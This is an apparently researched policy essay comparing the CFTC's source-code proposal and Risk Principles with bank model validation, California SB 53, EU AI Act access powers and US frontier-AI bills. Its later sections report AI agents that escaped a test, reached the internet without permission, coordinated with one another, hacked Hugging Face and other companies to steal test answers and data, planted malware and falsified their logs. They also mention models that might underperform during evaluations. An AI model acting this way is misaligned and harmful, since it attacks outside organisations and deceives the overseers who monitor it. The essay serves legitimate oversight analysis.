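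European regulators had already considered some rules on source code and dropped them. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority proposed that trading firms check that the programs they ran matched their documented source code. It also proposed that firms giving clients direct market access analyse those clients' code. According to Modern Markets Initiative, the regulator dropped both ideas after firms objected to the cost and to sharing secrets with one another. The parallel with the CFTC is loose because these proposals would have imposed duties on firms rather than given supervisors the power to see code.

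The trade groups also pointed to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement whose members promised not to demand source code as a condition of importing, selling or using foreign software. The agreement did little to support their case because the clause covered only mass-market software, not a firm's private trading system, and the United States withdrew from the agreement in January 2017, before it took effect.

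The later agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has a stronger clause, Article 19.16, which has no mass-market limit and also protects algorithms expressed in source code. But it allows a regulator to require a foreign owner to preserve code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The article does not require a subpoena. A special call to one firm after a market disruption would probably have fitted this exception. A general power to look at any firm's code at any time might not have, because the inspection must be specific.

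### Slot machines and the claim of no precedent

Critics repeatedly called the CFTC's plan unprecedented. In March 2016, FIA said it could find no government agency that routinely examined source code or other trade secrets without legal process. Modern Markets Initiative made the narrower claim that the plan was "without parallel among federal agencies".

State gaming regulators are a counterexample to the broader claim. In Nevada, a manufacturer that wants approval for a new slot machine must submit the source code written for it, and the regulator needs neither a subpoena nor a suspicion of cheating. Nevada's experience also gives firms a reason to worry about insiders. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the state's Gaming Control Board, used what he knew from his job to rig machines.

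The comparison with trading has limits. A slot machine's maker asks for permission to put it in casinos, and the approved program stays the same until the maker submits a new version. A trading firm does not need the CFTC's approval for its programs and may change them every day. FIA had made an exception for products that need a licence or certificate, which covers cases like Nevada's, and another for industries where physical safety is at stake, such as nuclear power, transport and medicines. Those exceptions leave a much more modest claim, that no agency had a routine power to examine the code of businesses that did not need its approval to use it.

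Even this may overstate how unusual it was for a regulator to ask for trading code. FIA wrote that the SEC sought code only by subpoena, but the agency's examiners had apparently made a few requests of their own by 2011. In its 2017 letter, Modern Markets Initiative warned about trusting regulators with code, citing an allegation that an SEC supervisor had unnecessarily requested trading code from firms and downloaded it onto a personal computer. If the allegation was true, it also means that at least one SEC official was able to get code. The CFTC's plan was new mostly because it wrote the power into a rule.

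### Code that belongs to suppliers

Many firms trade with software they license from another company. The second draft would have made those firms responsible for producing the supplier's code. A firm could have relied on a certificate from the supplier that the software met the rule, but it would have had to check that the certificate was accurate and get a new one after every material change.

Giancarlo thought this unworkable, and suppliers had already said they would not share their code. FIA explained that a trading system often combines parts from several companies, some of which license parts from others. A supplier might not know how a customer was using its software, and the customer might not be told when the supplier changed it. The hedge fund groups compared the rule to holding a smartphone user responsible for glitches in the phone's operating system.

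The CFTC reasonably worried that if the rule covered only programs that firms wrote themselves, firms could avoid it by licensing programs from suppliers. Regulators also often hold firms responsible for work they contract out. But a firm cannot hand over a file it has never had, and a certificate would not change that. A subpoena works better in this case because the agency can send it directly to the supplier.

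### How the proposal ended

Every CFTC commissioner, including Giancarlo, supported publishing the first draft. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) reports that the agency received 54 comment letters. It received another 19 after holding a public roundtable in June 2016 and reopening the comment period, all of which expressed concern about the proposal. Sherry's *Futures Industry, Watchdog Groups Weigh In on Reg AT* (2016) reports that some first-round criticism came from market watchdogs, who complained that the draft did too little to reduce risk.

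Much of the criticism was about registering with the agency and about detailed rules on how firms tested software and limited orders, rather than about source code. Firms were more willing to accept basic checks before orders reached the market. DSG's *Summary of Comment Letters Following the June 2016 Staff Roundtable* (2016) includes a suggestion to drop the source code provision and finish the less controversial parts. The CFTC kept the provision and added the special call.

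On 4 November 2016 the commissioners voted two to one to publish the second draft for comment. Massad and Sharon Bowen voted for it. Bowen, who wanted the agency to go further on automated trading, said that some traditional traders felt the market had tilted against them, and suggested pilot programmes to test tighter restrictions, according to FIA (2016). Giancarlo voted against it, saying that he usually voted to publish proposals even when he had substantial concerns about them, but would not this time.

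Donald Trump won the presidential election four days later, and in January 2017 Giancarlo replaced Massad as head of the agency, at first in an acting role. Powell (2017) reported from an industry conference that by March the CFTC was "reconsidering all aspects" of the proposal and had extended the comment period to 1 May. The agency eventually received 27 letters on the second draft.

In January 2017 the House of Representatives passed the Commodity End-User Relief Act, which would have required the CFTC to issue a subpoena before compelling anyone to hand over source code. Later that year Representative Sean Duffy introduced the Protection of Source Code Act, which would have put the same limit on the SEC. Both bills lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2019. They would have required a subpoena but not a high standard of proof, since *Morton Salt* would still have applied.

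Giancarlo never turned the proposal into a final rule, but he did not formally withdraw it either. The commission withdrew it in June 2020 under his successor, Heath Tarbert, by three votes to two. The majority also specifically rejected making firms produce source code without a subpoena, and said that the agency would not pursue such a rule. Tarbert called the source code requirement the most problematic part of the proposal. Brian Quintenz, another member of the majority, called it "likely unconstitutional", although no court had ever considered it.

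The two dissenters, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, did not defend the source code requirement. Berkovitz conceded that some elements of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far". They objected to discarding the rest of the proposal, especially the controls meant to stop faulty orders. Behnam complained that the CFTC had made no policy since 2016 to prevent trading disruptions. He cited the autumn of 2019, when the data generated by trading in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold. He thought message limits like those Regulation AT would have required might have prevented this.

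The dispute over source code probably contributed to that delay, though the industry's other objections and the change of leadership would have slowed the rule anyway. The withdrawal did not change the CFTC's subpoena power, and future commissioners could propose a similar rule.

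## The case for checking controls and results instead of code

In June 2020, the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and, at the same meeting, proposed a replacement that did not require anyone to hand over source code. The proposal was based on the idea that a regulator should focus on how trading programs affect a market and leave their design to their owners. An exchange can block an oversized order without knowing why a program sent it. The same limit will still work after the program changes, whereas a regulator who had read the code would have to read it again each time.

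### The three Risk Principles

The CFTC's final rule, *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), applies to US futures exchanges, not to trading firms. An exchange must have rules for its traders that aim to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must also run its own checks on every electronic order before the order can trade. After a significant disruption, the exchange must promptly tell CFTC staff what caused it and what is being done about it.

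The rule covers orders typed by hand as well as those sent by algorithms, because a person who adds three zeros to an order can do as much damage as a faulty program. The CFTC counts an event as a disruption if it starts with a trader and materially impairs other people's ability to trade, find prices or manage risk, so a firm whose program loses only the firm's own money has not caused one. Other rules cover deliberate manipulation.

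Suppose a trading firm installs a new version of its program, and a bug makes the program treat every completed purchase as failed and send the order again. Some exchanges, such as those run by Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), test a firm's connection before letting it trade, but that test would have come too early to catch this bug.

The exchange checks the size of each order and rejects any priced too far from the current price. The repeated orders have ordinary sizes and prices, so they pass. A message throttle, which limits how many messages a firm can send in a given period, is more likely to catch them. If the orders have already pushed the price up too fast, another control pauses trading in that contract. Exchange staff can then use a kill switch to shut the firm out.

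Afterwards the exchange may cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices and discipline the firm. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, forbids intentional or reckless conduct that could disrupt its systems. If the disruption was significant, the exchange emails the CFTC. The firm's programmers will need the code to find their mistake, but the exchange can take these steps without it.

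This approach also made suppliers' software less of a problem. A group of energy companies asked the CFTC to excuse traders from testing or updating software whose code they could not see. The agency called the request reasonable but left the matter to each exchange.

### What counts as reasonable

An exchange complies if its rules and checks are "reasonably designed" to prevent, detect and limit disruptions. It does not have to prevent every one, so a disruption does not by itself prove a violation.

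The CFTC judges for itself whether an exchange's controls are reasonable, without presuming that they are. It considers the exchange's products, trading volume and customers, and how similar exchanges handle the same risks. A message limit that suits a small grain exchange might be much too loose for one where hundreds of fast programs trade interest-rate futures. If an exchange's controls look unusual, staff may ask whether it has a good reason for them.

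The CFTC cited its 2019 case against the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees trades in US listed options, to show that it could enforce such broad standards. The agency found that the company had failed to put in place reasonably designed policies for managing financial risk and protecting its information systems.

Comparing exchanges with one another is a good way to find one with weaker controls than the rest, but it is less useful for finding a gap they all have. Such a gap is quite possible in an industry that shares its best practices.

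### Tarbert's argument and the objections

Tarbert (2020), in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of the Final Rule*, argued that exchanges understand the risks on their own systems better than the CFTC does and have a strong incentive to keep their markets working. Regulation AT would have fixed a list of controls in 2015, and futures volumes had since grown by more than half. Tarbert denied that his approach was "light touch", noting that the CFTC examines exchanges regularly and can reject their rule changes, bring enforcement cases and revoke their licences.

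Consumer and farm-policy groups questioned exchanges' incentives. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy warned that competition for new products could lead exchanges to relax their controls. Exchanges earn fees on trades, so the heaviest users of algorithms are among their best customers. The CFTC replied that its examiners could check whether an exchange's compliance staff had enough resources and whether commercial staff were interfering with their work.

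The surge of messages in interest-rate futures in autumn 2019 supports both sides. According to Behnam's statement in the CFTC withdrawal notice, the exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. The exchange knew what was wrong and did not need a federal rule to fix it, but it acted only after the surge had begun.

The final rule passed by four votes to one on 8 December 2020, with Behnam voting against it, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). He complained that the rule required nothing new of exchanges, but that its vague terms gave the CFTC a "blank check" to demand more later. Quintenz, who voted for the rule, agreed that it only codified what exchanges already did. Codifying those practices still has some value, because the CFTC would have a specific rule to enforce if an exchange later weakened its controls to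 win business.

Behnam's better objection was that the CFTC had withdrawn Regulation AT before its staff could study how automatic controls had performed during the oil price collapse of April 2020. On 20 April the price of a US crude oil future fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and ended the day at minus $37.63 a barrel. The fall set off several of the exchange's automatic controls, and Behnam called it the best available test of such controls. The collapse had real causes, including a glut of oil and the pandemic, so it doesn't show that the controls failed. But a regulator that relies on results ought to examine events like this.

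The CFTC cited a 2019 staff study that found no general link between the growth of automated trading and daily volatility. This is only mildly reassuring, because a measure based on closing prices could largely miss an event as brief as the flash crash.

In June 2020 Berkovitz voted against withdrawing Regulation AT and worried that the new principles were too general to be effective, though he supported publishing them for comment. By December the CFTC had clarified that the standard was objective and enforceable, and he voted for the rule rather than dissenting. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) called the rule "an incremental step" and said that he might still support more detailed requirements if exchanges and traders did not keep their controls up to date. Exchanges had to comply by 12 July 2021.

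### AI agents in the futures markets

The CFTC is now considering whether AI needs rules of its own. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in May 2026 that the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it oversees (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026). In October the agency scheduled a public panel on whether and how its existing rules apply when autonomous agents trade on someone's behalf (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). Late that month Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

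An exchange's limits on order size, price and message rate apply equally to AI agents and simple programs. Rules about conduct are harder to apply to an agent. If an agent chose its own strategy and flooded the exchange with messages, the exchange would have to decide whether the person who started the agent had been reckless.

### How bank supervisors check models

American bank supervisors use a related approach for the models banks use to value assets, set prices and decide who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on it in 2011 and revised it in April 2026. Under the 2011 version, a bank documented each model so that someone unfamiliar with it could understand how it worked and where it might fail. People who had not built the model and had no stake in it then validated it. Government examiners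 reviewed their work.

Validators examined the reasoning and data behind the model, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank had to find out why. If a supplier refused to reveal its code, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the results changed, or compare the model with another one.

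Unlike the exchange's approach, this one has somebody other than the developer look inside the model. That person works for the bank or is paid by it, which keeps the code out of government hands but makes independence harder to guarantee. Examiners can partly make up for this by asking what problems the validators found and whether managers acted on them. A validation team that has never rejected or restricted a model deserves some suspicion.

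### Safety frameworks and incident reports for AI

California adopted a version of this approach for frontier AI in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law lets developers choose their own safety measures but requires them to publish a description of those measures. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists its required contents, which include the company's internal governance, incident response plans and protection of unreleased model weights. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities and intended uses, and large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

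Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The law exempts both the reports and the summaries from public-records requests.

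New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise combines published safety plans with incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, which has long examined companies.

Like the CFTC's Risk Principles, SB 53 lets the company choose its controls, but it has no equivalent of the reasonableness standard, under which the CFTC can tell an exchange that its controls are not good enough. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework or lying about it, but a developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied.

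It is also hard to know how well the law is working. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. They used a software flaw to reach the internet without permission, left messages for one another on a message board, and falsified parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

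Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident largely explains this. It has four branches:

| Kind of incident | How it compares with the breach |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals model weights, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt, and the agents were after test answers |
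| A catastrophic risk comes about: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The known harm was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | The closest match, because the agents falsified logs, but they did so during a test |

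The last branch leaves some room for argument, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and such a test is not necessarily designed to elicit deception. The state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, blame the narrow definition, which focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

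Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition through amendments that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, reduced some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting trivial events, and the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But it also means that a developer can lose control of a model and not have to report it to the state if nobody happens to be hurt.

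The CFTC's duty to notify is better designed in this respect. An exchange must report a significant disruption even if nobody was physically harmed, and the agency refused a request to limit reports to cases of gross negligence or recklessness. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever a model exceeds its developer's limits and reaches another organisation's systems. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

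A regulator that has chosen not to look inside the model depends especially on reports of bad results. In this case the public learned of the breach from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom the company let in. OpenAI has since called for strengthening SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

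### Who can block a model's actions

The Risk Principles work because a trader's order has to pass through an exchange, a separate company that can refuse it. When a customer uses a frontier model over the internet, the developer can similarly filter requests, limit how many the customer sends and suspend the account. Unlike an exchange, the developer also built the system it polices, so it may be reluctant to conclude that its product is at fault.

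When the developer uses the model internally, there may be no outsider between the model and a potential target. OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own systems, within limits the company had set. Once they got past those limits, the first outside organisation with an obvious chance to stop them was their target, Hugging Face.

A cloud company that rents computers to a developer could cut off a dangerous model, but it would not normally know what the model was doing. Some developers also own their data centres, and some cloud companies build frontier models themselves.

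A more promising option would be for a separate organisation to control the connection between a developer's test systems and the internet. It could block unexpected destinations and shut off an agent that made too many connections, without seeing the model's weights. This would add a barrier that the developer's mistakes could not remove. But it would not stop a model from doing damage inside the company, and SB 53 does not require anyone to provide such a service.

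Even an independent gatekeeper would have a harder job than an exchange. Most of what matters about an order is in a few numbers, which a computer can check against fixed limits almost instantly. Software written by an AI agent might be a routine security test or part of an attack, depending on whose computer it targets and whether the owner has agreed. The gatekeeper would therefore often need to understand the task, perhaps with the help of another AI model. Mistakes would also be harder to undo, because an exchange can cancel a bad trade but nobody can reliably retrieve stolen data.

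Developers could follow the example of banks and give an internal team that did not build the model the power to restrict or stop its use. That would be worth doing, but government examiners oversee the banks' teams. California receives confidential summaries about internal use, but developers write these about their own assessments. Someone from outside would have to test the controls to find out whether they work, and for a model used only inside the company, that requires access to the company's systems.

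## Compulsory access to frontier AI models in Europe and the United States

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model, including its source code and weights, and to fine a developer that refuses. The United States has no comparable law. Its government tests models under agreements that developers can leave at any time, although two bills in Congress would make some kinds of access compulsory.

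Before August the Commission also had to rely on persuasion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access for months before the company agreed in June to share the model. Under the new rules the Commission could have set a deadline for access.

### When a European evaluation can start

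The power to compel access comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. The Commission set out the procedure in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

The European Commission will usually start with documents, which Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand from any developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied with the Act. It may also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

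The second ground is easier to meet, because the AI Office doesn't have to request documents first. This ground covers only models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, but in practice that includes every frontier model. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office, may prompt an evaluation on this ground, but the office can act without an alert. It must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but doesn't need the board's consent.

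Before demanding access, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. A developer would be wise to welcome this dialogue, since it can use it to propose a less intrusive way of answering the Office's questions.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Under the regulation, the decision must also specify which technical means, tools and components the developer has to provide, and on what conditions.

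The decision may also set a minimum speed and capacity for access. Otherwise, a developer could give the Commission access but provide replies so slowly that an evaluator who needed a hundred thousand of them would never finish. The regulation forbids any other technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

Article 92 itself mentions access through an API, the channel through which one program sends requests to another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation spells out what those means may include:

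- the model's source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while an evaluator is using it
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

Access can even go beyond what employees have, because the regulation says that access "is not limited to" that level. Article 92 never mentions weights, but it probably covers them, because it grants access to the model, and the weights are a more essential part of a model than its source code is. If a developer objected that an implementing regulation can't add powers to the law it implements, the argument would therefore probably fail.

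The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the Commission wanted to know how often a model answers dangerous questions, it could hardly justify asking for the weights, because it could put the questions to the model. It would have a better case for requesting the weights if it suspected that the model was performing below its ability during tests.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test questions might train the model to answer them, or work out what the Commission suspected.

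But companies also use access logs to detect theft. If a hacker took over an evaluator's account while logging was off, the developer might not notice the weights leaving its systems. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep a log of its own. It would be safer to hide the content of the tests but record who connected and how much data they took. The words "to the extent necessary" can be read to allow this.

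### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts. It may appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose from a list compiled after a public call, or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

When judging an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security before appointing them.

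The European Commission can therefore weigh a past contract without treating it as an automatic bar. It probably needs that flexibility, because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that make them. The Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn as a member of the panel. He is a founder of Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

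A developer may have the opposite worry, that an expert is too close to a rival. It can send the Commission reasoned objections but has no veto. Under the regulation, the Commission can end an appointment over such objections only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not qualify.

### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. The 2026 regulation extends these duties to outside experts, but it sets no date for deletion and gives the developer no way to check that it has happened. This matters more for weights than for documents, because a forgotten copy of the weights on an expert's computer would be a complete working part of the product.

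A developer's secrets may also reach a competitor's lawyers. When the Commission moves to fine a company, that company has a right to see the evidence, and the file may contain documents from other developers. The regulation lets named outside lawyers and technical experts read the full file, but not the company's employees. If one of these lawyers or experts takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be told. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them too.

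The Commission can also overrule a claim of secrecy if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The owner then has one week to object.

### Fines and appeals

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for refusing access as for breaking the Act's other rules. A developer could therefore face the full fine for keeping evaluators out, even if its model is safe.

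Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In an emergency, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

A developer that objects to the access decision itself can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Under Article 92 the developer therefore has to go to court, whereas in the United States the agency has to do so if the recipient of its subpoena refuses to comply. The developer also has to act quickly, because a later ruling in its favour can't undo what evaluators have already learned from studying the weights.

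### How this compares with the CFTC's special call

| | CFTC special call (2016 draft) | EU access decision | Broader power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The commissioners, by a vote each time | The Commission, on one of two grounds, after the AI Office consults the AI Board | CFTC, slightly, because its draft set no specific grounds |
| What it covers | Source code and settings of trading programs | Source code, weights, hosting systems and any access employees have | EU, by a wide margin |
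| Whether the regulator takes copies | It could, and records law would probably have stopped it destroying them | The rules don't forbid it, but the AI Act requires deletion after use | CFTC |
| Written safeguards | A ban on releasing trade secrets, with other protections left to staff | Secrecy duties, a limit to necessary data, security checks on experts | CFTC, because fewer rules bound it |
| What the owner can do | Refuse, then defend itself in any enforcement case | Sue to annul the decision, object to experts, answer findings before a fine | CFTC, because the owner had fewer options |

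The EU can inspect far more of a company's technology than the CFTC proposed to, but the CFTC would have faced fewer restrictions on the little it asked for. Trading firms objected mainly to the lack of legal process. The European rules are clearly better on that point, though they still provide less legal protection than a subpoena because no judge is involved unless the developer sues.

The European Parliament and the member states wrote the EU's access power into a statute, while the CFTC tried to create its own by rule, under a much older law. A change of commissioners was enough to end the CFTC's plan, but removing Article 92 would take new EU legislation.

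### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had its first chance to use these powers almost as soon as it got them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had hacked three other companies some months earlier. A contractor had given a test environment internet access by mistake. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), the models stole data from one company and planted malware at another.

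*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said without naming the companies that the office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

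Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission therefore seems to have requested information under Article 91 but not yet demanded access to either company's models. If it finds the replies inadequate, it will have met the first ground for an evaluation.

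Even formal proceedings may be slow to produce a result. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, Meta and others soon after the rules took effect for large platforms, but none led to a fine in the first year.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

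The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Some of the models had also already been released, and an exclusion for testing before release is hard to apply to a model that customers are already using. Freedman and Hadfield write that one of OpenAI's models was publicly available at the time. Only one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model, according to a US senator's letter in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

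The Act also does not exempt everything that people call research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may come under the Act when they publish code and models alongside their papers. This warning applies less to a company that keeps an experimental model to itself.

The Commission therefore has a good case for the released models, but its case for the unreleased ones is uncertain. If the exclusion covers unreleased models, the Commission could not apply Article 92 to a model until its developer put it on the market. By then the developer might have been using it internally for months.

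### American testing by agreement

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring companies that trained AI models above a set amount of computing power to report to the Commerce Department. They had to report on the training, the results of safety tests, who held the weights and how the company protected them, but they did not have to hand over the weights. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the department had finished a rule to make the reports quarterly.

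The US government now relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of fewer than 200 people in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it early access to models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. It has no power to block a release or require a company to submit a model.

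CAISI's access is voluntary for developers but can be quite deep. Developers often send it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so that its staff can see whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A regulator whose legal right covered only the public version would learn much less. But a developer can withdraw from the arrangement when it has the most to hide.

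The companies may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The dispute was about government use of the models, not testing, but it showed other developers that refusing the government can hurt a company.

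### Two bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. On request, developers would have to provide whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and design. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

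This power would be broader than the one in Article 92 in some respects. The Department of Energy would not have to show that documents were insufficient or identify a particular risk, and the bill explicitly covers training data. The bill also has almost none of the European safeguards. It provides for classified testing, but has no procedure for contesting a request and no rules on where the department would keep the weights, who could copy them or when it would have to delete them. The department has long experience of guarding secrets, since it is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, but the bill would leave it to decide how to protect some of the most valuable files in the world.

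Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the second bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026 with four co-sponsors, as listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would keep the government further from the models than the first bill by relying on two kinds of private examiner.

Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The auditor could see all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could require the auditor to work on the premises and forbid it to copy or remove anything.

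The largest developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge whether the framework was good enough, which California's SB 53 leaves to the developer. It would report at least every six months and cover models used only inside the company. Developers could impose only reasonable and narrowly tailored security rules on the organization, and its report would have to disclose any important limit on its access.

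Officials could read the unredacted report and its supporting material, and could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. They would have no general right to the weights, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds.

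The bill would also close the gap in SB 53 that let the Hugging Face breach go unreported. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model, even if no one is hurt, and developers would have to report such an incident within 72 hours. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws among its targets. A state could no longer require a developer to give auditors its weights or training data.

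Neither bill is close to becoming law. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was still pressing for a committee to take it up and hoped to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

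### What developers object to

The most important court case so far concerns training data. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI models, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the choice of training data is a trade secret, that forced publication would take its property without compensation, and that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

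In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. He found that xAI had described its secrets too vaguely to show that a summary would reveal them. The ruling was preliminary, so it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

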